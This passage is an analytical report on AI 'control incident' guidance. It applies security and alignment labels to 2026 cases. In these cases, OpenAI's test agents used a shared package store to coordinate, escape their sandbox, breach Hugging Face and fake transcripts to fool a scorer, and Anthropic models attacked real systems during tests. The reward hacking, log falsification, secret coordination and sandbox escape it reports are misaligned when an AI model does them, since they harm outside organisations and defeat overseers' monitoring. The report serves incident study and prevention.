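The definition also drops the requirement that limited the clause. The AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas an ordinary security incident targets a computer system. The agencies' examples include unauthorized financial transactions, unauthorized messages to outsiders and misuse of physical machinery. Anthropic's calendar message would count if it was significant enough, because the agent worked around an implicit rule against sending messages.

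The definition includes neither "misaligned objectives" nor "specification gaming". It covers an agent that goes beyond its limits, whatever the reason. This makes the category much easier to use, but it excludes agents that do the wrong thing within their limits. The coding agent that faked the refund calculation, for example, edited only the file it was supposed to edit. It may have broken an implicit policy against faking repairs, but that policy concerns the quality of the work, not its scope. The expense agent is even more clearly excluded, because deciding claims is its task. The definition also doesn't distinguish an agent with a wrong goal from one that crossed a boundary by mistake.

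One of the practices does preserve a lesson from alignment research. If an incident happens during training, the agencies advise developers to recover in a way that neither reinforces the bad behavior nor makes future misbehavior harder to detect. An ordinary security guide would have no reason to include this, because repairing a server doesn't make its later faults harder to detect. The agencies can give this advice because their main audience is the organizations that train and test the models. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* quotes CISA as singling out systems that the public can't use yet. The practices may also apply to deployers, but an ordinary customer doesn't train the model and so can't use this advice.

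TechRadar's opinion piece *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, calls the exclusion of attacks a blind spot for companies that a stray agent might harm. Those companies have the same damage to repair whether or not somebody hijacked the agent. The definition also requires operators to know the cause of an incident before they can label it. For example, an operator who finds that an agent switched off updates can't call it a control incident until they have ruled out a planted instruction.

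Still, the exclusion is useful to developers. If they counted hijacked and misaligned agents together, better filtering of prompt injections could hide a rise in agents that misbehave on their own. The agencies ask developers to keep the model's weights, reasoning and rejected tool calls, which gives developers a much better chance than customers of telling the two apart.

### Why the replies gave the clause so little room

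Perhaps the respondents gave priority to problems they already had. CAISI's first question was about threats "currently affecting" agents, which encourages that kind of answer. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops login standards, says the most pressing threat today is people sharing their credentials with agents. The Frontier Model Forum calls prompt injection "currently unsolved".

But respondents also wrote about attacks that had barely begun. Anthropic says that its list of attack methods comes from its own research and testing, not from observed incidents, and that most attackers still make more money from phishing or ransomware. By March 2026, misaligned behavior was no more hypothetical than these attacks. Replit's agent had already deleted a production database with no known attacker, and Mallah had plenty of experiments to cite. Current experience alone doesn't explain why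 attacks got so much more attention than misalignment.

The other possibility is that a security consultation led people to look for an attacker. The Forum's "rogue action" is the best evidence, because its definition doesn't require an attacker but the only cause it gives is an attack. FDD (2026), a national security think tank, puts adversarial manipulation first among its concerns and starts with backdoors. CAISI's own summary and questions also pointed people towards attackers.

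This explanation has a gap too, because respondents raised several problems that involve no attacker, including careless ones such as sharing a password with an agent or using an unsafe configuration. BSA, a software trade group, included agents' autonomous behavior among the threats unique to them, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Respondents may have written mainly about problems they could solve or sell a solution to. Security teams know how to fix password sharing and unsafe configurations. Wallsten and Oh Lam also note that several companies promoted their own approach to agent identity as the foundation for everyone else. That doesn't account for the Forum, whose members train models and could correct a bad reward, but a joint filing may contain only what all the members were ready to sign.

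The October practices are some evidence that timing mattered. They came from security agencies and build on the same incident guide whose examples all begin with an attacker, so the security framing didn't keep the agencies from writing about uncompromised agents. The public record had changed since March. By TechRadar's account, four AI companies had disclosed roughly 30 cases between July and October in which agents took unauthorized actions during training or evaluation. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the agencies are not the people who answered CAISI, and the White House had already asked for guidance on AI incidents in 2025.

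The security frame still seems to have influenced what the agencies defined. Security teams can specify boundaries in advance and monitor whether agents cross them. Boundary crossing was also the most visible feature the disclosed cases shared, though an agent that pays for a family holiday because there is a receipt hasn't crossed a boundary.

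## The incidents of 2026 described in both vocabularies

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two reports describe the incident: OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization. The reports give enough detail to test how well each security and alignment label fits the same event.

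### What the agents did

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a given software flaw into a working attack. An agent proves it has succeeded by retrieving a "flag", a piece of data held by the target program. The instructions allowed agents to use only the specified flaw. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone in a sandbox without internet access, though the agent could install software from a shared package store. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards against hacking to measure the models' full ability.

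Models have solved 78% of OpenAI's 898 tasks, leaving 198 that no model has ever solved. Wijk and colleagues report that ExploitGym's creators estimate 30% to 40% of the targets are impossible to break with the intended flaw. If so, some of the recorded solutions must have been cheats.

Agents stuck on impossible tasks looked for another way to pass, and some found they could leave messages for each other in the package store. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. Agents also reached the internet through the store, found Hugging Face login credentials that people had accidentally exposed, and broke into parts of the company's production systems between 11 and 13 July. About 700 agents took part, most of them running on an internal research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July and connected it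 to Hugging Face the next day.

CSIRO describes the agents as looking for answers, but Wijk and colleagues judged that they were mainly trying to understand how the scorer worked. Within hours of finding each other, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had concluded from a paper about ExploitGym that the scorer would check their transcripts (the records of each agent's actions) and fail any agent that had obtained the flag by an unintended route. They put most of their effort into fooling this check. OpenAI had not set it up, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

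GPT-5.6 Sol classified the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, based on their reasoning. It labeled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' transcripts. It identified the scorer as the main motive for around 60% and solutions or transcripts for roughly 30%. These classifications may be unreliable because the investigators had six days at OpenAI and no time to check them carefully, and because GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the attack.

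### The five questions

No outside attacker started this, so it fits the NIST clause on uncompromised models. The agents that joined later are harder to classify. Messages from unfamiliar senders drew them into a new project, which resembles prompt injection, except that the senders were other OpenAI agents. Under the October definition of a control incident, their actions were "uninstructed" only if another agent doesn't count as an adversarial source.

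OpenAI was both developer and operator, and it had put the limit in writing, whereas the gym-booking case requires guessing at an unstated wish.

The agents were skilled and pursued the wrong goal, but they were also mistaken about how the scorer worked. If they had understood it, they would presumably have submitted the calculated flags instead of breaking into Hugging Face. OpenAI would then have had no break-in to investigate, but its results would have included false passes that overstated its models' hacking ability.

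Knowing they were taking a test didn't restrain the agents. The transcripts contradict Fortune's (2026) suggestion in July that the models may not have considered the work cheating. One agent noted that attacking outside systems was beyond the intended scope, then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did.

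As for the attached control, each label suggests a different one.

### Five labels for one event

OpenAI calls the behavior reward hacking and found earlier examples in training. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It got access to the original, copied it and earned a reward. This kind of cheating became more common over the training runs that produced the internal model. This explains why agents kept looking for ways to pass after honest work had failed. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 93% of those discussed on the message board, and an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

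Some agents gave up their own chance of passing by running experiments that could wreck their task, so that others would learn something about the scorer. Reward hacking does not explain this. Some of these agents believed their chance was already gone, but others had plenty of budget left and reasoned about helping their "peers". OpenAI thinks the models generalized from training with an official collaboration tool, where working with other agents was rewarded. This looks like goal misgeneralization, though it is not a clear case, because training later rewarded unofficial collaboration too. Under either term, the remedy is to change the training by correcting the rewards and adding situations in which agents should keep to themselves.

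Someone looking for excessive agency would start with the package store. The agents needed to install software, but they didn't need to leave each other notes or reach outside websites, so OWASP would treat these as excess functions. Tightening each agent's permissions would not have removed all of them, because the minimum permissions needed to install packages also let an agent post messages. OpenAI would have had to change the store itself. A review of permissions would also have missed the access that the agents gained by exploiting unknown flaws, because nobody had granted it. The label doesn't explain why the agents wanted to get out, but it leads to the sensible remedy of cutting unneeded connections and putting several independent barriers around the rest.

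The term "rogue agents" fits the incident only under OWASP's broader wording, because the joint guidance uses it for agents that somebody has compromised. The term does draw attention to the agents' cooperation. OpenAI calls the incident the first known case of "an automated agent collective acting offensively without authorization". The obvious remedy is to shut the agents down, and OpenAI stopped all training and use of the internal model on 25 July.

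But the term suggests a few bad agents among many good ones, whereas Wijk and colleagues found that over 90% of the 533 agents already active on the message board before the attack took part in it. Only a small share of the tens of thousands of agents under test joined the board, but many of the others may never have found it. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model also found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to the store. Shutting down the first model alone would not have prevented this.

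The term "drift" fits the months before the attack better than the attack itself. The first message on the store dates from 12 May, when an agent in training asked the others for a file it couldn't reach. When OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs, it found that the overall rate of unauthorized communication had stayed fairly constant while serious cases, such as sharing data, had risen sharply. A monitor that only counted messages would have detected little change, and a baseline recorded in June would have included use of the message board as normal behavior. The term also leaves out the cause of the change, which here was partly the training reward. The remedy is to monitor behavior during training and intervene when it passes a set threshold.

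Much of the harm to Hugging Face was to confidentiality, since the agents obtained production credentials, some private data and four private code repositories. They also changed Hugging Face's systems, which was an integrity failure. Integrity matters more for OpenAI's own evidence, because the agents learned to make a transcript show a false command or result. They hoped the scorer would see what looked like an honest success, and they rarely reasoned about deceiving people.

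Wijk and colleagues found such fakes in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, all of them small and obvious tests. OpenAI, however, writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately see. These findings are hard to reconcile unless OpenAI means different logs or different attempts. As with the payroll agent's log entry, the remedy is to keep a separate record that the agent can't reach, which would expose a fake but not explain why the agent made it.

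### The remedies OpenAI chose

OpenAI's plan covers containment, monitoring, alignment and incident response, without settling on one label. It includes some version of every remedy above. The company removed the package store from these test environments and is adding stronger sandboxes with two separate layers of network control. It is also extending automated monitoring of models' reasoning and actions to training and evaluations. For alignment, it plans more reward models that penalize unsafe behavior, training on how agents should treat unverified messages, and thresholds for intervening in a training run.

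The containment measures are the easiest to check, because an outsider could test whether an agent can still get out. OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, but that claim relies on hindsight, because the company now knows what to look for. OpenAI also found that using the prompt and software from its commercial products could cut the tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold, a striking result for a measure that takes fairly little effort. Unlike a filter that blocks hacking, a prompt telling agents to stay within bounds need not interfere with a test of hacking ability.

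OpenAI names impossible tasks as a significant factor, but surprisingly, none of the measures in its plan is specifically about finding or removing them. Finding them all would be difficult, since OpenAI says it can't ensure that every training problem is solvable as intended. It could instead let agents report that a task is impossible and reward them when they are right. The closest measure in the plan is training models to be more honest about their potential failures.

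### "Security incident", "misaligned" and "misconfiguration"

OpenAI's wording changed as it learned more. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) published its first notice under the heading "Security" and called the event a "security incident". By 26 August, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) described actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

Other accounts emphasized different parts of the August findings. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reported a failure of alignment as much as of security. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), from a security research firm, focused on missed warnings and weak governance. These accounts don't contradict each other, but someone who read only one would get a different idea of what needed fixing.

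Anthropic's main word for its own cases was "misconfiguration". On 30 July it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained access to real organizations' computers during hacking tests. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that the models reached the internet "due to a misconfiguration inside a third-party evaluation environment".

Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the models treated real systems as part of the exercise, and that one fictional target shared its name with a real company. If a model attacks the target it was assigned because it believes the target is simulated, it has made a factual mistake, which isn't evidence of a misaligned objective. The term "excessive agency" fits these incidents well, because the models had internet access that the testers never meant to give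 them.

But the misconfiguration was present in all three incidents, and the models responded to it differently. IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 continued its attack after recognizing that the system was real. It reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. An internal research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. The internet connection can't explain this difference. Anthropic's explanation that it had turned off its usual safeguards for the tests can't either, because Anthropic says they were off for all the models and that all the models kept their safety training.

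The UK AI Security Institute reported another case on 4 August, in which Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorized actions online during a test. The model again ran without its usual safeguards against hacking, but this time its internet access was intentional. "Misconfiguration" refers to the weakness that let a model reach a real system, but to judge the model's objective, a reader needs to know what it did after it had evidence that the system was real.

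### CAST and the Hugging Face case

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend Causal Analysis using System Theory (CAST) as the method for finding root causes, but they don't explain how it works. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed CAST for investigating accidents. It treats an accident as a failure to keep a system within safe limits, which can happen even when every part works as designed.

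The investigator first states the loss and the limit that should have prevented it. The investigator then maps who or what controlled each part of the system, what instructions each controller gave, and what information it got back. For each controller, the investigator asks what it was responsible for, what it did, and why that made sense given what it believed at the time. Finally, the investigator looks for problems that affected several controllers, such as poor communication, and recommends changes. The aim is to avoid stopping at a single root cause or person to blame.

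Here the loss is the break-in at Hugging Face, and the limit is that an agent must not act on systems outside its test. The table is a reconstruction from the two August reports. Everything in the last column is inference except the agents' belief.

| Part of the system | Its job | What happened | Likely belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards and scoring | Credit only intended solutions | Training rewarded some cheating | A pass means an honest solution |
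| Package store and network | Supply software and block the internet | The store carried messages and outside traffic | The store is safer than the internet |
| Agents | Use only the specified flaw | They attacked Hugging Face | The scorer will read our transcripts |
| On-call staff, 27 June | Stop dangerous activity | They let the evaluation continue | Hacking is normal in a hacking test |
| Staff repairing the store, 5–6 July | Prevent another compromise | They closed the known holes | The holes were the main problem |

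The first row records a flawed objective and the second a flawed boundary. A review of permissions might miss the flawed objective, just as a review of the training rewards might miss the flawed boundary. CAST also covers how the two affected each other, and here the flawed boundary probably helped teach the model the wrong objective. It let agents in training get files and help by routes that OpenAI never intended, and training sometimes rewarded these workarounds, which could make them more common. OpenAI says the research agents that set up a new message board in July had trained while an earlier one was in use.

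The repair in early July shows that fixing only the boundary may not keep agents contained. The agents' heavy use of the store had knocked it offline, and staff found that someone or something had gained administrator access. They brought a rebuilt store online early on 6 July, and the hacking evaluations resumed the next day. Just after midnight on 8 July, agents reached the internet again. Some tasks were still impossible, and the model still had the habits it had learned in training.

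CAST depends on evidence that outsiders may not have. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to examine whether misbehavior can be traced to particular training runs and whether the developer's fixes address the causes. Both questions were outside the scope of the investigation by Wijk and colleagues, so the first row of the table relies mainly on OpenAI's own account.

The fourth row may be the most useful to other companies. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings. On 27 June, staff traced an alert to the ExploitGym agents and found that they were using the store as a message board, but advised that there was no need to stop the run. The leaders responsible for incident response still didn't understand the board's significance when they dealt with the outage in early July.

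OpenAI says behavior like this doesn't always fit traditional safety or security categories and can take several specialist teams to recognize. It is writing a protocol for misalignment incidents that sets out which behaviors staff must escalate, which teams must respond and who can stop a test. Under it, agents that secretly coordinate across separate runs would be a reason to escalate even if no intruder was involved.
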